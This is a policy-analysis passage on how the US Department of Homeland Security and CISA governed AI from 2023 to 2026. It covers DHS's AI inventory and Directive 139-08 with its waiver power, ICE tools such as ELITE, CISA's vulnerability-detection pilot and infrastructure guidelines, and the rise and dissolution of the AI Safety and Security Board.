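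EconoTimes also reported that GAO reviewed the January inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information. This review may have followed up on GAO's 2023 recommendation that DHS complete its inventory. GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the information, not whether the systems worked, so its finding provides little evidence about their accuracy or bias. On disclosure, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

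The promise to avoid bias also has less support from federal rules than it did in 2024. OMB's earlier guidance explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 version omits that explicit requirement, though it still requires an impact assessment and plans to address negative effects.

### Directive 139-08 and its revision

Five days before the change of administration, DHS replaced its 2023 policy statement with the more detailed Directive 139-08. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* listed the banned uses. Staff could not rely on AI as the sole basis for law enforcement action or for denying someone government benefits. They also could not use it for "unlawful or improper" mass surveillance, or for decisions that unlawfully or improperly considered race, religion, disability, predicted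 future behaviour and similar factors.

The Trump administration kept most of this in a revision that took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the main changes, and *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025) reports the original wording on sustainability.

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
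| Improper large-scale surveillance | Banned | Still banned, with minimal changes |
| Chief privacy officer | Must ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Must ensure that AI "complies" with them |
| Equity and underserved communities | Language promoting equity | Removed or edited |
| Environment | AI contracts should assess sustainability and efficiency | Removed or edited |
| Sharing | No comparable instruction | DHS must share its AI models and code across government and release code publicly |
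| Waivers | No comparable power | The Chief AI Officer may waive any requirement, including the bans |

The new duty for the chief privacy officer is narrower, because a system can comply with every existing rule and still leave people with less privacy. Bowman thought that publishing code under the sharing requirement could be "a real transparency gain", but warned that a component might reuse a model for a purpose that nobody had reviewed.

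The most important change is the waiver power. OMB already let agencies' chief AI officers waive its minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, but the DHS waiver power also covers uses that the department has banned outright. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said. He objected that the Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver without independent review by the privacy and civil rights offices, need not tell Congress or the public, and can leave it in force indefinitely. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so it cannot permit illegal discrimination. The power therefore matters most for bans that go further than the law, such as the ban on relying on AI alone for enforcement action. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expected that a capable official would always find a justification for a waiver.

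The 2025 directive banned improper predictions of future behaviour, but even without a waiver, the ban's reach depends largely on what DHS considers "improper". ICE used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Despite the ban, ICE listed the tool as a high-impact use and retired it only in the first half of 2026.

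ICE also awarded a $125 million contract in September 2026 for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud in advance. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI was subject to governance and reporting rules, and that its information office would assess any AI in the contract against the revised directive. This response does not answer the concern about waivers.

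### The argument that a human reviews the output

DHS justifies most of its 46 exemptions by saying the AI only supports a human decision. Its best-known example is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that ICE uses to find people it wants to deport. According to the inventory, ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check these leads before deciding what to do. DHS therefore says the output is not a principal basis for any significant decision.

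That description may be incomplete. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE material, first reported by 404 Media, indicating that ELITE can also map potential targets, build files on individuals and score how likely an address is to be current. It also cites reporting and officers' sworn testimony that ICE has used the tool to find "target rich" areas. If so, ELITE can influence which neighbourhoods officers go to, before anyone reviews an individual lead.

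In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, objected more broadly that people cannot review an AI's output independently, because seeing it influences what they do next. She also wrote that DHS had declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, which is an overstatement because Mobile Fortify has that label. Her reasoning could also make almost any AI tool high-impact, because people use most of them to inform some decision.

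Her example of surveillance towers on the border is more persuasive. The towers' software looks for people in camera images and alerts agents. DHS says the software is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" them. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. An agent can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the image, but cannot correct for a person the software missed.

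With ELITE, officers can at least compare an address with other records before they act. The protection this gives depends on how often they do so and how often they reject the tool's suggestions. DHS could publish both figures without revealing whom it is looking for.

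## The work on national AI safety and outside partnerships

The second and third lines of effort concerned AI outside the department, both the systems that airlines, software firms and power companies build or buy and those that attackers use against them. Mayorkas could direct DHS's own components but had almost no authority over how anyone else used AI. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, other federal agencies oversee many of its sectors, and Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. An executive order can direct agencies but cannot by itself create new legal duties for companies. DHS therefore did most of this work by assessing risks, publishing advice and bringing people together.

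### CISA's earlier roadmap

CISA had its own plan four months before the department did. On 14 November 2023, two weeks after the executive order, CISA announced a roadmap for 2023 and 2024 with five lines of effort:

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work.
2. Help government agencies and companies adopt AI software that is secure.
3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI.
4. Work with other agencies, other countries and the public.
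5. Build up AI expertise among CISA's staff.

CISA (2023) treated AI as a kind of software and held that ordinary security practice still applied to it. It wanted manufacturers to build security in from the start so that customers did not have to add it later. It also promised guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws, and a trial run of reporting an AI flaw through the existing process for other software.

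The weak point was how CISA planned to judge its success. For protecting infrastructure from malicious AI, it proposed counting the "number of publications and engagements" that raised awareness of the risks. This measures CISA's activity but does not show whether a water company, for example, is any safer. CISA conceded that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find and said it would develop more specific ones.

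### Using AI to find software flaws

The easiest commitment to check was a pilot to test whether AI could help detect weaknesses in government systems. From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA compared AI detection products, mainly newer ones based on LLMs, with products that did not use AI. Staff tested both kinds in security assessments of other agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. DHS announced on 29 April 2024 that CISA had completed the pilot, and the report went to the White House on 26 July, the day it was due.

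CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a product that barely improved their results, and some products behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences were. The executive order had also asked for help in fixing flaws, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) described the DHS tools as ones to "identify and close" them, but the published findings cover only detection.

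They also became outdated quickly, because CISA had tested only products available by the end of 2023. By July 2026 it was running Mythos, an Anthropic model, on federal source code (Tarre, 2026, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*). Reuters' sources said it had already found multiple vulnerabilities, but did not say how many or how serious they were. Chris Traynor, who tests companies' defences by trying to break in, expected such scans to produce many findings that no attacker could exploit, leaving experts to sort through them. Another security specialist, Jacob Krell, argued that power and water companies also needed access to the tool. CISA can scan federal code, but it can only offer help to a private utility.

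### The infrastructure guidelines of April 2024

On the day it announced that the pilot was complete, DHS published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA led the writing, according to DHS (2024). Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* summarised the three kinds of risk they covered:

- Attackers may use AI, for example to write malicious software or to deceive staff.
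- They may also target an AI system on which a plant or network depends, for example by tampering with its data.
- An AI system may fail without any attacker, because of poor design or maintenance or because staff rely on it too much.

The guidelines set out four steps for operators, which follow NIST's framework: build a culture of managing AI risk, work out where and how they use AI, measure and track the risks, and act on the most important ones. According to Security Affairs, CISA also stressed that risks depend on context and that some sectors might need their own guidelines. The guidelines therefore give a water company a method for thinking about its AI, but few specific instructions for a treatment plant.

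Operators did not have to follow the guidelines. *Artificial intelligence in critical infrastructure*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, places them in a growing body of "soft law" on AI, meaning guidance without legal force. President Biden's order gave the White House 240 days from the completion of the guidelines to coordinate steps by the agencies that oversee infrastructure towards making suitable parts mandatory. Counted from 29 April, that period ended on 25 December 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

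DHS also lacked a good understanding of where the danger was greatest. The agencies overseeing the infrastructure sectors had sent it their first AI risk assessments by January 2024, as the order required. GAO examined all 17 and found that none had measured the level of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Without this measurement, the agencies could not fully match safeguards to risks. They had been short of time, but GAO also blamed gaps in the instructions DHS had given them.

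DHS issued a better template in August 2024 that closed some of the gaps, and agreed in December to close the rest. It had not done so by February 2026. By then the Trump administration had paused the wider infrastructure policy for a review, and DHS estimated that it would finish in March 2027, more than two years after GAO had urged it to act quickly.

### The report on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

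In late April 2024, the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the study the order required on AI and these weapons. DHS published the 24-page report on 21 June, MeriTalk reported.

The main concern in the DHS report was that AI could make expert knowledge easier to get. Public AI tools could help someone learn what biological weapon to make and how, but that person would still need a laboratory. "Cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might let them get the physical work done anonymously, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

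Axios' *DHS* (2024) noted that the report, besides treating AI as a threat, proposed AI that could spot signs of an attack in advance, trace an attack to its source or check compliance with weapons treaties. The report also acknowledged that some biological and chemical models of the time failed often and made things up. This limited the immediate danger, although the report expected accuracy to improve.

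Most of the recommendations were for the federal government to write new rules or guidance. The table draws on Nextgov/FCW and on FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

| Subject | Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep sensitive data, such as genetic sequences that make a pathogen dangerous, out of public databases | Federal government, then database owners |
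| Dangerous answers | Set test questions for LLMs and thresholds for unacceptable responses | Federal government |
| New AI models | Let outsiders test models before release, and report hazards afterwards | AI developers |
| Laboratories | Make one official responsible for the step from digital design to physical material | Biological laboratories |
| High-risk tools and services | Check who the customers are | Suppliers |

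None of these proposals was binding. The report identified the lack of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research as a major obstacle. It built instead on safety promises that large AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, thought the companies meant well but told FedScoop, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job." That is a good argument for detailed guidance, but the report often did not give it. For instance, FedScoop could not tell what the proposed tests for LLMs would involve.

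DHS said it would pursue the recommendations through groups led by the White House and use the analysis in its own planning and purchasing. The report also suggested that the new AI Safety and Security Board could help share information about these risks, according to CDO Magazine. The board ended less than nine months after the report's release.

### Partners and the AI Safety and Security Board

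The third line of effort covered cooperation with outsiders, which DHS depended on because it could not compel them. Washington Technology reported that DHS planned to work with NIST and the departments of Justice and Defense. CISA set out to bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together in JCDC.AI, a group within its existing joint cyber defence programme. It also planned to write security guidance with other countries.

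The board was the most prominent of these partnerships. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes its duties as "solely advisory". Mayorkas chaired it without a vote. He could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms and dismiss them at will. Citing the sensitivity of the subject, he also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to open their meetings and records to the public.

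Mayorkas announced the 22 founding members of the board on 26 April 2024, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reproduced the department's list. Thirteen members ran companies. Ten of these were technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and the other three were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence company Northrop Grumman. Five members came from civil-rights groups, research institutes and other non-profits, three were public officials, and one, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, represented a university. DHS said the board would help power grid operators, among others, but no electricity company, water company, bank or hospital had a seat.

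The public argument was about another absence from the board, that of Meta, then the leading provider of open AI models. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported worries that this would weaken the board's claim to be collaborative. According to Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, Mayorkas said that he wanted the key developers of AI and had deliberately left out social media companies. His explanation is not very convincing for Meta, because it was both, and DHS was working with it on the LLM pilots at the time.

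a16z, a venture capital firm, went much further in an op-ed for the Wall Street Journal. It saw the board as an example of how large companies had fed security agencies "an anti-open-source message" to protect their position. The firm invests in smaller technology companies and so had its own interest in the dispute. The board could not restrict open models, since it could only advise the secretary, and only about infrastructure. But advice can shape later rules, and Maginative raised a similar concern that companies might steer policy in their own favour.

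### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS published on 14 November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. It addressed unclear responsibility for AI failures. For example, an electricity company may use a model that one firm developed and that runs on another firm's computers. If the model fails, each of the three can assume that preventing the failure was someone else's job. The board had found that everyone in this chain needed clear guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

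Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists the groups that the framework assigned roles to. Cloud providers were to vet their suppliers, control access to their systems and protect their data centres. AI developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of the riskier ones. Infrastructure operators were to account for AI in their cybersecurity, monitor how the systems performed and tell the public how they used them. The framework also gave roles to governments and to civil society, which could contribute research and help set standards.

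The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the framework moved AI governance forward with "targeted and practical guidance" for each group. But like the April guidelines, it was voluntary. A cloud provider that ignored its part would face no penalty under the framework, though an electricity company could make the same demands in a contract. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, passed the framework on to them within a week. WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) said DHS intended the framework to be a "living document", open to revision.

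### How the board ended

On 20 January 2025 Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary, dismissed every member of every DHS advisory committee. In a memo quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, he gave his reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making sure that the department put national security first. He invited the former members to reapply. In a harsher statement, quoted in Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*, a repost of a news report, the department said it would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas that attempt to undermine its national security mission". Neither the memo nor the statement made a specific accusation against the AI board.

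Republicans defended the dismissals as normal for a new administration, but Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wrote to Kristi Noem, the new secretary, on 29 January that removing everyone with no replacements ready was "brash and shortsighted". He accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but asked her to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors. Peters was mainly concerned with committees required by law and with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese hack of telephone companies. The AI board appears only in a list attached to his letter.

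The dismissals left the board without members but did not abolish it. Revoking the executive order had not clearly abolished it either, because Mayorkas had also relied on the secretary's power under the Homeland Security Act to create committees. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) formally closed the AI board, which had existed for little more than ten months, and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. Noem acted under a presidential order on cutting the bureaucracy, and her only stated reason was that closing them was in the department's best interest.

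The same notice weakened other partnerships in the third line of effort. It ended both a council for universities and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for the government and infrastructure companies. Technology executives later got another way to advise the government through a White House council that President Trump announced in March 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was on both this council and the earlier infrastructure board. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg now had a place and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not. The new council advises on technology in general, so it does not directly replace the infrastructure board.

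### CISA after the cuts

CISA's roadmap is still on the agency's website, but its pages are stamped "ARCHIVE". The file's URL dates that copy to April 2025. The archiving may have been routine, since the plan covered only 2023 and 2024.

The loss of staff was more serious. In August, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had left CISA since President Trump took office. A Washington Post article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring*, put the loss in 2025 at nearly 40%. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that they were getting less support from the agency. House Democrats asked GAO to investigate and pointed out that the administration was planning to rebuild CISA while its budget proposed cutting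 nearly 900 more positions.

CISA began some rebuilding. In September 2026 it was preparing to hire about 250 people and setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A strategy published the next month set out a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

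Despite the cuts, the agency kept publishing advice about AI. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, still online in 2026, deals with the computers that control physical equipment. It warns, for example, that a model of an industrial process can become less accurate over time. In October 2026 CISA and the National Security Agency urged the developers of the most advanced models to strengthen the closed environments where they test them. Johnson (2026) noted in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance was voluntary. Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December CISA advised organisations on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly.

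These publications extend the work CISA planned in 2023 to newer threats. It is less clear whether anyone still uses the April 2024 guidelines or the November framework. Operators never had to report whether they followed either document, and the board that helped write the framework no longer exists to revise it.

CISA's place in national AI policy is also uncertain. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and CISA helps the Treasury and the Pentagon run it (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). But the White House left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.
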